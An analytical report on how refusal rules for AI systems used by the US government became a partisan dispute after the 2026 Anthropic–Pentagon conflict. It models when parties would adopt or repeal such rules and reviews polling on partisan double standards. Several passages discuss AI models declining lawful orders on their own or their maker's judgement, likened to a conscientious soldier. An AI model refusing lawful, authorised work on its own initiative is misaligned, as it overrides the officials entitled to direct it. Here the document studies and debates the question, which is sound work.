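# Setting AI refusal rules for government before knowing which party will govern

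## What AI refusal rules in government are and why they became a party dispute

An AI refusal rule names requests that an AI system used by government must not carry out. Developers can build such a rule into a model, a vendor can write it into a contract, and a legislature can put it in a statute. Officials now use large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to analyse foreign intelligence, answer research questions and support military operations. Developers train these models to refuse some requests.

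Most refusals raise no political question. The hard cases involve lawful orders, which an official has legal authority to give, whether or not they are wise. If a model refuses such an order, someone outside the chain of command has decided what the state may do with its own tools, usually months earlier and without knowing the case. But if models carry out every order, the state no longer needs the consent of the people who used to do the work.

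AI refusal rules became a party dispute in the United States in February 2026, when President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude because Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use. Much of the argument about that episode mixed up quite different kinds of rules, so it helps to separate them first.

### Training, contract and law

Developers can build refusals into a language model by training it, partly on written principles, until it declines certain requests no matter who makes them. Only the developer can change that training. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way a company patches ordinary software. Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one, and cloud providers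 and the Defense Department then test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations. The order gives no figure for how long this takes, but the steps suggest weeks or months.

A government customer who dislikes a trained refusal can ask for a different model or switch vendors. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, ran into some refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. National security users have had their own models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025.

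A contract, by contrast, relies on the customer's promise not to use the model for certain things. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nothing in the software enforces these prohibitions. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. The two prohibitions, which were at the centre of the dispute, were therefore promises by the customer rather than refusals by the model. Anthropic and the department could quickly rewrite them by agreement, and without agreement they would lapse with the contract.

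Law is the slowest to change and applies most widely. A statute needs both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature, and it binds every vendor and every later administration until Congress repeals it. Some rules that people loosely call law are easier to change. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, is the department's own policy, and a secretary can revise it without asking Congress. In classified work, the government's own lawyers are the first to interpret legal limits, and courts may not consider the question until years later, if ever.

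An "any lawful use" term lets the government use an AI system for any purpose the law permits, with no further limits in the contract. How the term affects the model's training is less clear. If the model declines a lawful task, a department with such a contract has grounds for complaint but no quick way to fix the model.

### From a contract negotiation to a ban

For about two years, the government treated Anthropic's limits as unremarkable. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were in the department's usage policy throughout.

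Talks over a new deployment on the department's GenAI.mil platform began in autumn 2025. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. His case for the limit on autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He said Claude could not yet do the job reliably and mistakes would be grave. Defence manufacturers commonly give warnings of this kind. On surveillance, he said Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". That second argument is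 a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and it is much easier to see why elected officials would resent hearing it from a supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

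Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump posted that the country would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. He directed all agencies to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

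Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had accepted use for all lawful purposes while keeping control over its own safety systems and stating its own limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. The deal relied less on the usage policy to limit use and more on the model and the systems around it, where a vendor's refusals are harder for the customer to negotiate away and harder for outsiders to inspect.

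Anthropic received formal notice of its designation on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about draft contract language. He said "I think we are very close here", but no deal followed.

### Two courts and two statutes

Because the department had relied on two separate statutes, Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, and it filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's boycott and the designation challenged in her court. The department could still replace Claude with another supplier by ordinary means. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism,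 and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view. On April 8 it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the Department of War obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The conflict with Iran had begun days after the February ultimatum. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

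Much of the divergence comes from the statutes' wording. The statute before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the statute before the appeals court, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority relied on two episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The department feared deaths if a model stopped cooperating mid-operation, and the majority thought that fear reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson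 dissented, reading the Act as requiring malice, as the other statute does.

The underlying facts look weaker in Lin's order. The agency refusals came from the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had dealt with them. Michael's account of the military operation rested on a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a contractor, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department before the ban that he did not object to the use in question. The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

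For refusal rules, the appeals court's reasoning about training matters more than what happens to one supplier. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the department's operations even if the company has no access to a model after delivery. On that reading, a vendor that trains a model to decline some lawful military tasks gives the government a ground to exclude it. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a firm critical of the ruling, ask in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics contractor that will not send staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk as well. A refusal that Congress required would presumably be easier to defend, because the vendor would be obeying the law rather than adding its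 own restrictions.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts seldom grant such petitions, but Morse thinks this one is likely to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the petition had appeared by late November, when one designation was under a permanent injunction and the other was still in force.

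The positions had not softened either. On November 20, in a television interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

### The case for leaving lawful uses to officials

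Hegseth's post of February 27 stated the officials' argument most bluntly, saying that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Despite the abuse around it, this is a serious position. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a programme, and judges can stop an unlawful one, but none of them chose Amodei. Nor can a democracy easily grant a veto to one company and withhold it from the next. If Anthropic may decline to help with surveillance that Congress has permitted, another vendor may decline to help enforce immigration law or collect a tax. The government's powers would then depend on the politics of whoever sells the best model that year.

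There is also a practical complaint alongside the democratic one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in a December 2025 meeting that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer in the field might reasonably think the company was placing itself in the chain of command.

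In his statement of February 26, Amodei conceded the main principle, that the department "makes military decisions", and he offered more than once to help it move to another supplier. The best reply to the talk of a veto is that a vendor who declines a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself said that he had many other vendors to choose from. But this reply weakens as the number of capable vendors shrinks. If three companies can build a frontier model and all three forbid the same use, their terms of service start to restrict the government much as a law would.

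The other difficulty is the word "lawful". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have blocked nothing the department wanted to do, and Anthropic would have gained very little from them. Yet both sides let a large contract collapse over them. Principle and pride may explain part of that, but the more natural explanation is that each side could imagine uses that the law permits and the limits would stop. For example, an agency that buys location records from commercial data brokers may well stay within current law. Most of that law's drafters never pictured a model combining millions of such records into a file on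 each citizen, and "any lawful use" would let the government do this until Congress acted.

### The soldier who refuses

The argument on the other side is that governments have always needed people to carry out abuses of power. A leader needs soldiers to fire on a crowd and clerks to rig an election count. Some will refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, and leaders often decide against giving an order because they expect this. If AI systems do that work and obey every instruction, the leader needs far fewer people, and this check on power disappears even though no one voted to remove it.

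Anthropic makes this argument in its AI constitution, the document of principles it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law, and tells it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. It tells Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether the person gains power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or depends on concealment. These tests don't mention any party, but they require judgement, and in a divided country people will apply them differently to the same president.

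The analogy with soldiers and civil servants supports only some AI refusals. American military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders, even ones they think unwise, and to refuse manifestly unlawful ones. The soldier is therefore a good model for a rule against helping with a coup, but a poor one for a contractual limit on surveillance, because a court might well uphold the surveillance. The civil servant is closer to the disputed cases. An official who strongly objects to a lawful instruction can protest in writing, ask for a transfer or resign. Enough resignations will embarrass a minister, but the minister can fill the posts and carry on. Anthropic's offer to help the department find another vendor resembles such a resignation, but a model that remains in use and declines part of the work does not.

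Human refusal also comes from many separate people. One soldier in a platoon may refuse an order while the others obey, and each decides based on the situation he faces. Copies of a single model will tend to decide alike because they share training that one company completed months earlier. Their refusal could be a much firmer check than human refusal, since nobody can threaten a model's family or pension. It could also fail everywhere at once if the training is wrong or the government replaces the model.

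Anthropic states in the constitution that it covers mainline, general-access Claude models, and that some models trained for specialised uses do not fully fit it. *Time* magazine, citing the company, reported in January 2026 that models deployed to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Claude Gov may still have trained refusals, since it has some of the commercial model's protections according to Lin's order, but the public cannot see which ones. The constitution, which likens Claude to a conscientious soldier, may therefore not govern the versions of Claude that soldiers use. The known limits on those versions were the two in the usage policy. Anthropic can also revise the constitution at any time.

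### How the limits acquired a party

A ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons is not inherently left-wing or right-wing, and the people who argued about it in court did not divide neatly along those lines. The briefs supporting Anthropic that Clearinghouse listed came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and a group of Catholic theologians. Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026) noted in April that Republican presidents had appointed all three appeals judges, including Henderson, who dissented. However, Trump had appointed the two judges in the majority, and President Biden had appointed Lin, so the rulings could be read as partisan.

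Leaders on both sides also tied the dispute to party politics. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Amodei claimed in a leaked memo that the administration disfavoured the company partly because it had not supported Trump. After that, people with no view on autonomous weapons could quickly form one based on which side the president took. Surveys discussed later in this report examine how far people did so.

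Lin's order describes the limits as the status quo for two years, so they began in Biden's term, before anyone knew that Trump would return to office. Their early start did not protect them. One company had set them in its own terms of service, neither party had endorsed them, and few voters are likely to have heard of them before a president attacked them.

Anyone who writes a refusal rule for government now faces the same suspicion. If people approve of refusal when they distrust the president and condemn it when they trust him, careful wording can only partly allay that suspicion. A limit adopted in 2026 restrains Donald Trump first, and his supporters will assume it was aimed at him. Many people who favor the limit will also have him in mind, so there is little reason to expect their support to last once a president from their own side wants the same tools.

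## Why a rule chosen before the election might be fair, and when it would last

One way to address that suspicion is to agree on the rule before anyone knows which party it will restrain. Orchestras do something similar when they audition players behind a screen. Suppose Democrats and Republicans agreed on a list of requests that government AI must refuse, without knowing which of them would govern when the list took effect. Each would have to consider the list both as the party giving the orders and as the party its rival might use the AI against.

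Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), a guide for law students, distinguishes looking at a rule ex post, backwards from the present, from looking at it ex ante, forwards from before its effects are known. A refusal rule seems to need the ex ante view more than most rules do, because people disagree so much about what AI should do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to start by searching for the true moral principles. One obvious way to look for such fair principles is to choose them before knowing who will gain.

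A party may sincerely agree to a fair rule in 2026 and have good reason to drop it in 2029. The theory is mostly about how to reach an agreement, and much less about why the winner would keep it.

### From Rawls's veil to the partisan veil

The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked readers of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to imagine people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, wealth or talents. Kluth (2009) points out in *The veil of ignorance* that nobody has ever been, or could be, in that situation. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever ends up worst off, since any of them might be that person. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare instead.

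Someone choosing a refusal rule behind Rawls's veil would not know her party, or whether she would be a president, a drone operator or an immigrant whose name is in a database. The test is demanding because she has to worry even about uses of AI that both parties would welcome. Its practical effect is limited because members of Congress know who they are, and they can admit that a rule is fair in Rawls's sense and still vote against it.

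In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assume that people choosing a general rule know who they are today but cannot predict how the rule will affect them over many years. Each therefore has a selfish reason to pick a rule that would be tolerable from most positions. George Mason used this argument at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He told his wealthy colleagues that the course of a few years would "distribute their posterity throughout the lowest classes of Society", so they should look after those classes now. In some ways the argument fits a political party better than a family, since a party can expect to lose office within a decade or so.

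Buchanan and Tullock were writing about the choice of a constitution, and they expected ordinary lawmaking to remain a struggle for advantage. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule extended the idea to ordinary lawmaking in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), where he looked for existing legal rules that keep officials unsure who will gain from their decisions. Under these rules, officials know which side they are on but not which side will benefit.

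Vermeule found four tactics that produce this uncertainty. A law can apply only to future conduct, so that legislators cannot pick out people who have already acted. It can be general, unlike his example of a statute that puts to death "anyone named Vermeule" who steals from now on. A refusal rule written for one department under one president would have a milder form of the same fault. A law can be durable, so that it will govern cases nobody can foresee. Or its start can be delayed. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so a member who votes for a raise may lose her seat and the raise may go to her opponent.

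Vermeule claims much less for these rules than Rawls does for his. Vermeule's are meant to stop the crudest self-dealing, which every serious idea of fairness condemns. That aim suits refusal rules fairly well, because the parties don't need a shared theory of justice to agree that no president should use AI to spy on opposing candidates or falsify a vote count.

Nearly all the constitutional examples in Vermeule's survey restrain Congress, which is a warning for anyone who wants to restrain the executive with veil rules. Vermeule suggests that the framers feared busy legislatures and timid presidents, and that veil rules make institutions less active by removing self-interest as a motive. Hegseth's complaint about vendors with a veto belongs to the same tradition, which goes back to Alexander Hamilton's praise of "energy in the executive". But Vermeule concedes that the pattern might look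 exactly backwards in an age of powerful presidents, and he notes that ordinary statutes have filled part of the gap. The Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, pushes federal agencies towards general rules that apply only to the future.

The partisan veil is the narrowest version, in which neither party knows which rule will help its candidates. *Election Law Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Flanders, 2012) considers election rules made under this condition. Its examples include the requirement that voters spell a write-in candidate's name correctly, which mattered in Lisa Murkowski's Senate race in Alaska, and the residency rule that Rahm Emanuel's opponents used against him when he ran for mayor of Chicago. The people who wrote those rules could plausibly not have known which party they would hurt. Flanders concludes that judges may owe such rules a kind of deference they do not owe to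 rules written for partisan advantage, because setting aside a rule made behind the veil would undo an earlier democratic decision.

If that is right, a refusal rule passed by Congress behind a partisan veil would be a good answer to the objection about unelected executives, because elected officials would have made it without knowing whose orders it would block.

But the partisan veil hides only which party will govern. Both parties still know that they are large and have a fair chance of governing, and neither has to imagine being a small protest movement or a foreign national. *Designing Redistricting Institutions* (Cox, 2006) argues that letting a supermajority draw electoral districts would make it harder for one party to rig the map against the other, but would probably lead to more maps that protect sitting members of both. Two parties writing refusal rules together could likewise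 forbid the surveillance of politicians and give no one else any new protection.

### When both parties would sign

A small model shows what the partisan veil requires. The numbers are an illustration and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a party has probability p of governing next term. If it governs with unrestricted AI, it gains b. If its rival governs with unrestricted AI, it loses c. A refusal rule removes both the gain and the loss, so the party's result under the rule is zero. Without the rule it can expect pb − (1 − p)c. It therefore prefers the rule when

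(1 − p)c > pb.

If b is 1, c is 3 and p is 0.5, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.5, so the party signs. Its rival faces the same odds and stakes, so it signs too. Neither has to care about fairness, because each gives up a benefit worth 1 to avoid an equally likely harm worth 3.

The odds don't have to be even. With these stakes, a party signs as long as its chance of governing is below c/(b + c), or 75%, so both parties sign if each has a chance between 25% and 75%. If c equals b, that range shrinks to even odds, where both parties are indifferent. If c is smaller than b, there are no odds at which both would sign.

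The argument works only for uses of AI that hurt the party out of power more than they help the party in power. Using AI to spy on opponents or to pick critics for tax audits probably qualifies. Most government work does not. If AI lets an agency pay pensions faster, the opposition's voters benefit too, and neither party has a reason to forbid it. The argument therefore supports a short list of refusals, not a general power for AI systems to decline lawful orders that their makers find objectionable.

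Forecasting is the first threat to the agreement. Parties have polls and election models, and a party that puts its chances of winning at 80% already does better without the rule, so it has reason to walk away. Cox worries about this in redistricting, where voters' growing loyalty to their parties has made the results in each district easier to predict. The same loyalty may make presidential elections harder to predict. When two parties of about equal size keep most of their voters, a few swing states decide the result, which is very hard to predict two years ahead.

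Many states have no such uncertainty. Utah has not elected a Democratic governor since 1980. If Utah's Republicans put their chance of winning the next election at 95%, their expected harm in the example is 0.15 and their expected gain is 0.95, so they have no selfish reason to sign. This is a large gap in the argument, because states run police forces, prisons and welfare systems, where much of government AI will operate.

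The model also suggests that a governing party will be most willing to sign when it expects to lose. Brown, summarising the political scientist Carles Boix, describes the same pattern in the choice of voting systems. Ruling parties that fear decline switch to proportional representation, which lets them keep a voice as a minority. A president's party that is far behind in the polls might come to favour refusal rules, and its opponents would then hesitate instead.

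A neutrally worded rule can also burden one party more than the other. Cox gives the example of a requirement that electoral districts be compact, which critics say would consistently help Republicans, whose voters are spread more efficiently across the map. Refusal rules have the same problem because the parties want different things from AI. For example, a ban might prevent the government from using AI to combine commercial location data into files on individuals. A Republican administration might want such files to find people in the country illegally, while a Democratic one might want them, perhaps less urgently, for tax or firearms enforcement.

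Suppose the first party would gain 4 from governing with unrestricted AI and would still lose 3 if its rival governed with it. At even odds, its expected gain of 2 exceeds its expected harm of 1.5, so it refuses to sign. It would sign only if its chance of governing fell below about 43%. The other party, which would gain 1, is still eager to sign and will probably accuse the first of wanting to abuse power, although both are applying the same formula.

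Cox does not think unequal effects are enough reason to reject a rule, since a lopsided rule may still be the best one available. The parties could also offset unequal effects by combining rules, for example by pairing limits on AI in immigration enforcement with limits on AI in tax audits. But by then they would be bargaining with full knowledge of how each item would hurt them, and the result would depend on which side was stronger that year. According to Vermeule, the framers from large and small states often pursued their short-term interests despite their speeches about posterity, and they too had to settle the major choices through frank bargaining.

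Levitt, another scholar of election law, replied to Flanders in *You're Gonna Need a Thicker Veil* (2012). The complaint that the veil is too thin looks fair for AI rules on particular policies such as immigration, where everyone can see whom a rule will hurt. It has less force against rules about elections, courts and the treatment of political opponents, where the parties' interests are more symmetrical. Experiments are needed to test whether real politicians become more even-handed when they cannot see who gains.

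### After the winner is known

Now suppose both parties signed and the election winner is in office. It can gain b immediately by repealing the rule, but it is harmed later if its rival wins the next election and has unrestricted AI too.

Let q be the governing party's chance of re-election, and let d be its discount factor, meaning the weight it gives to the next term compared with this one. Counting only these two terms, the party repeals if repeal costs it less than

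b + d(qb − (1 − q)c).

With the same stakes as before, even odds, and a discount factor of 0.8, repeal gains the party 1 now. Next term the party has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 3, an expected loss of 1, which it discounts to 0.8. The net gain is 0.2, so the party repeals if repeal costs less than 0.2.

The party has the same values as when it signed the rule, fears its rival as much, and faces the same odds in the next election as it did in the last. The only difference is that it now holds office for certain, for one term. Supporters of the rule will call the repeal hypocrisy, and sometimes they will be right, but a party that was sincere when it signed would face the same temptation.

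The temptation to repeal the rule grows quickly as the party's chance of re-election rises. If that chance is 0.7, the expected loss next term falls to 0.2, or 0.16 after discounting, and repeal is worthwhile at any cost below 0.84. Above 0.75, the next term no longer deters repeal, because the party expects to gain from unrestricted AI in that term as well.

AI makes this worse if it helps incumbents stay in office. A government could use it to find and pressure its critics, or to tailor official messages to each voter. Repeal would then change the odds of re-election as well as the benefits. Suppose the party has an even chance of re-election under the rule and a 70% chance without it. The threshold is 0.84 if the party places no value on holding office itself. If it values another term at 5, the extra 20 percentage points add 0.8 after discounting, and the threshold rises to 1.64. The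 rule is therefore weakest against the use of AI to stay in power, which is the abuse the parties had most reason to prevent.

However, AI that could keep a party in power for decades would also make losing much more frightening, so c would rise. That makes both parties keener to sign before the election, and it should make a nervous incumbent more careful. But it does little to restrain a leader who is confident of winning, because a loss that almost certainly won't happen hardly affects the decision, however large it is.

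This result depends heavily on the two-term horizon. If the party in the even-odds case also counts a third term, it adds another expected loss of 0.64 and would keep the rule even if repeal were free. A patient party can therefore keep the agreement out of self-interest alone. Vermeule doubts that politicians are so patient. He argues that decision-makers who discount the future heavily will follow their short-term interests, however long the rule is due to last, and that uncertainty about the distant future only gives them another reason to ignore it. A second-term president, who cannot run again, has less reason than his party to think about who will govern next.

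Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose the governing party is sure its rival would scrap the rule on taking office. The party would then suffer the harm of 3 if the rival took office, whether or not it repealed the rule now. Repeal gains it 1 this term and an even chance of another 1 next term, worth 0.4 after discounting, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to 1.4. Vermeule makes this point about impeachment. Neal Katyal, another law professor, had argued that Republicans judging a Democratic president would be moderate, because Democrats might later use the precedent against a Republican. Vermeule answered that later Democrats could always explain the precedent away, so Republican restraint would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

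### What makes repeal expensive

If self-interest won't reliably keep the rule in place, the rule has to be hard to remove. An ordinary statute offers some protection because repealing it takes another statute, which in the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, although majorities have changed that practice when it suited them. A governing party may also struggle to persuade its own members. *Manipulating Electoral Rules*, a draft Stanford dissertation, treats this as one of the main constraints on parties that want to rewrite voting systems, because a change that helps the leadership can harm others in the party. Similarly, a senator who expects to be in opposition in six years may oppose repeal because it would also free the next president from the rule.

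Congress cannot simply declare its statute permanent. Posner and Vermeule begin *Legislative Entrenchment* (The Yale Law Journal, 2002) with the principle that one legislature may not bind its successors. If a refusal rule required a two-thirds vote of Congress for repeal, a later majority could try to repeal that requirement first. A constitutional amendment would be far stronger, but it needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. Few people would want to go through that for a technology that may change a lot in five years, and a mistake in the text would be nearly as hard to remove as the rule itself.

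A government may be able to get around a rule without formally repealing it, so the protection a rule gives depends on how hard it is to find the easiest way around it. The Emoluments Clause of the Constitution bars members of Congress from taking a federal office if its salary rose during their term. When a president has wanted to appoint such a member anyway, Congress has cut the salary back to its old level and treated the problem as solved, leaving the text of the clause unchanged. This is known as the Saxbe fix. A refusal rule against "mass surveillance" could be avoided in a similar way if government lawyers decided that analysing purchased data was not surveillance.

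Drafters can respond by making the rule more specific, but Vermeule shows that a very specific rule covers very few future cases, so officials can avoid it. He also shows that drafters who know whom they want to catch can use specific wording to target them. For AI, the best compromise may be to describe the forbidden result in general terms and list examples that clearly count.

Refusals built into a model's training are also hard to remove because training and testing a replacement takes time. If that took six months of a four-year term, the winner in the even-odds example would gain only 0.875 this term instead of 1, and the threshold for repeal would fall from 0.2 to 0.075. The delay makes a real difference when the temptation to repeal is small, a much smaller one when the threshold is 0.84 or 1.64, and almost none if another vendor has an unrestricted model ready.

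### A statute that takes effect on 20 January 2029

Congress could apply the partisan veil in the United States by passing a refusal statute now that takes effect on 20 January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. There are precedents for legislating early. In 1886 Senator John Sherman recommended a bill on counting electoral votes because it had come up early in an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". After the disputed election of 2000, an essay published by the Hoover Institution urged settling the open questions of election law while nobody knew which candidate the answers would help.

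Delaying the statute until January 20, 2029, would remove the complaint that it was aimed at Donald Trump. His term ends that day and the Constitution bars him from being elected again, so he could sign it without giving up any of his own power. Republicans and Democrats in Congress would be legislating without knowing who the next president would be. They also would not know what AI will be able to do in 2029 or what their own party will want from it, which would make it even harder to write the rule to their own advantage.

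Many Democrats, however, would see a serious drawback in a statute that left the present administration unrestricted for more than two years. They would be accepting a restraint on a possible Democratic president and getting nothing in return until 2029. The delay makes the rule look fairer to Republicans because it exempts the Republican now in office.

Choosing a rule early also means choosing it with less knowledge. Vermeule imagines a constitution in which every law takes effect ten years after it passes. He expects the results to be disastrous, because ill-informed legislators of a decade earlier would have written all the law in force. AI changes a lot even in two years. A statute drafted in 2022 would probably not have mentioned the uses now in dispute. A broad ban on falsifying election results would probably stay useful, while a technical definition of an autonomous weapon might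 not.

If a refusal statute has a fixed start date of January 2029, legislators will be uncertain about who will gain from it only if they pass it early. Each new poll during 2028 would reduce that uncertainty, and by December they would know who had won. The Constitution's limit on banning the import of slaves had the same problem. It stopped Congress from imposing a ban before 1808, and Congress passed one in 1807, when, as Vermeule notes, there was no uncertainty left about who would gain and who would lose. A delay that runs from the date of enactment avoids this, because it postpones the effect by the same amount whenever Congress acts. Congress could provide that the refusal statute and any later amendment take effect only after the next presidential election.

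Even a statute passed well before the election could be repealed before it took effect. There are 74 days between the election on 7 November 2028 and the inauguration, when everyone would know the winner but the rule would not yet have restrained anyone. If Republicans kept the presidency and held both houses, the outgoing Congress could repeal the statute in December with Trump's signature. A Democratic winner would probably have to wait until the inauguration, since Trump would have little reason to help.

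From 20 January the delay has no further effect. The new president has at least one term ahead and, unless already limited to one, will hope for another. The ex post calculation then applies, with a threshold of 0.2 if the next election looks even and 0.84 or more if the president expects to win it.

Delay would be more useful if it also applied to repeal. Suppose any repeal took effect only after the next presidential election, much as the Twenty-Seventh Amendment postpones a congressional pay rise. The governing party could no longer gain 1 this term by repealing the rule. Repeal would affect only the next term, when the party might be out of power. Its expected value to the party would be −0.8 at even odds of re-election and −0.16 at a 70% chance, so the party would leave the rule alone unless it put its chances above 75%. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment's delay is binding because it is part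 of the Constitution. If the delay on repeal were only in a statute, the same majority that wanted immediate repeal could remove it in the same bill. But its members would have to vote openly to free their own president from a limit that many of them had accepted before they knew who the president would be.

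## What surveys show about judging refusal by who is in office

If a party openly voted to free its own president from a limit, voters who hold both parties to the same standard would punish it, including some who had backed the president. But if voters object only when the other party does this, the governing party has little to fear, because most of those who object already opposed the party.

Polls about AI refusal date from a few weeks in early 2026. But pollsters have been asking Americans for about twenty years what limits there should be on a president's power, and more recently what should happen to officials who won't obey the president.

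### Closing Congress, under four presidents

The longest run of evidence comes from a question about shutting down Congress, not about AI. The AmericasBarometer, a survey designed to study Latin America's fragile democracies, also asks people in the United States whether the president could ever be justified in doing this. *It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024) compared Democrats' and Republicans' answers in seven surveys between 2006 and 2021, under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. Earlier studies had found Republicans more willing than Democrats to accept breaches of democratic norms, and some scholars attributed this to Trump's rhetoric or to Republican voters' personalities. Another possible explanation was that those studies all took place while a Republican was president.

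In surveys, an average of about 27% of people whose party held the White House could accept the closure of Congress, compared with about 11% of people whose party did not, a gap of 15.8 points. Acceptance was highest among Republicans late in Trump's first term, but over the whole period neither party was consistently more accepting than the other.

The gap between the president's supporters and his opponents was 10 points when his party also controlled Congress and almost 27 points under divided government. Summing the regression terms shows that about 22% of the president's supporters accepted closing a friendly Congress and about 35% accepted closing a hostile one. This makes sense as self-interest, since a president gains little by closing a Congress that agrees with him. It also suggests that a refusal rule will look popular as long as it blocks nothing the governing party wants. The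 exact size of the extra gap is uncertain, however, because only three of the seven surveys took place under divided government, and one of them was the survey with the exceptional Republican figure.

Littvay and colleagues also ran two surveys of their own, in August 2020 under Trump and in December 2021 under Biden. These had sixteen questions about breaches of current norms, from enlarging the Supreme Court to banning protests and ignoring court rulings. After Biden replaced Trump, average support for these breaches fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Averaged over both years, the difference between the parties was only 3 points.

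Some answers didn't track which party held the presidency. Republicans became even more willing after 2020 to let candidates reject election results, and Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in both years of changing the size of the Supreme Court. Results were also mixed for the questions that most resemble a refusal rule, those about lifting institutional restraints on the president.

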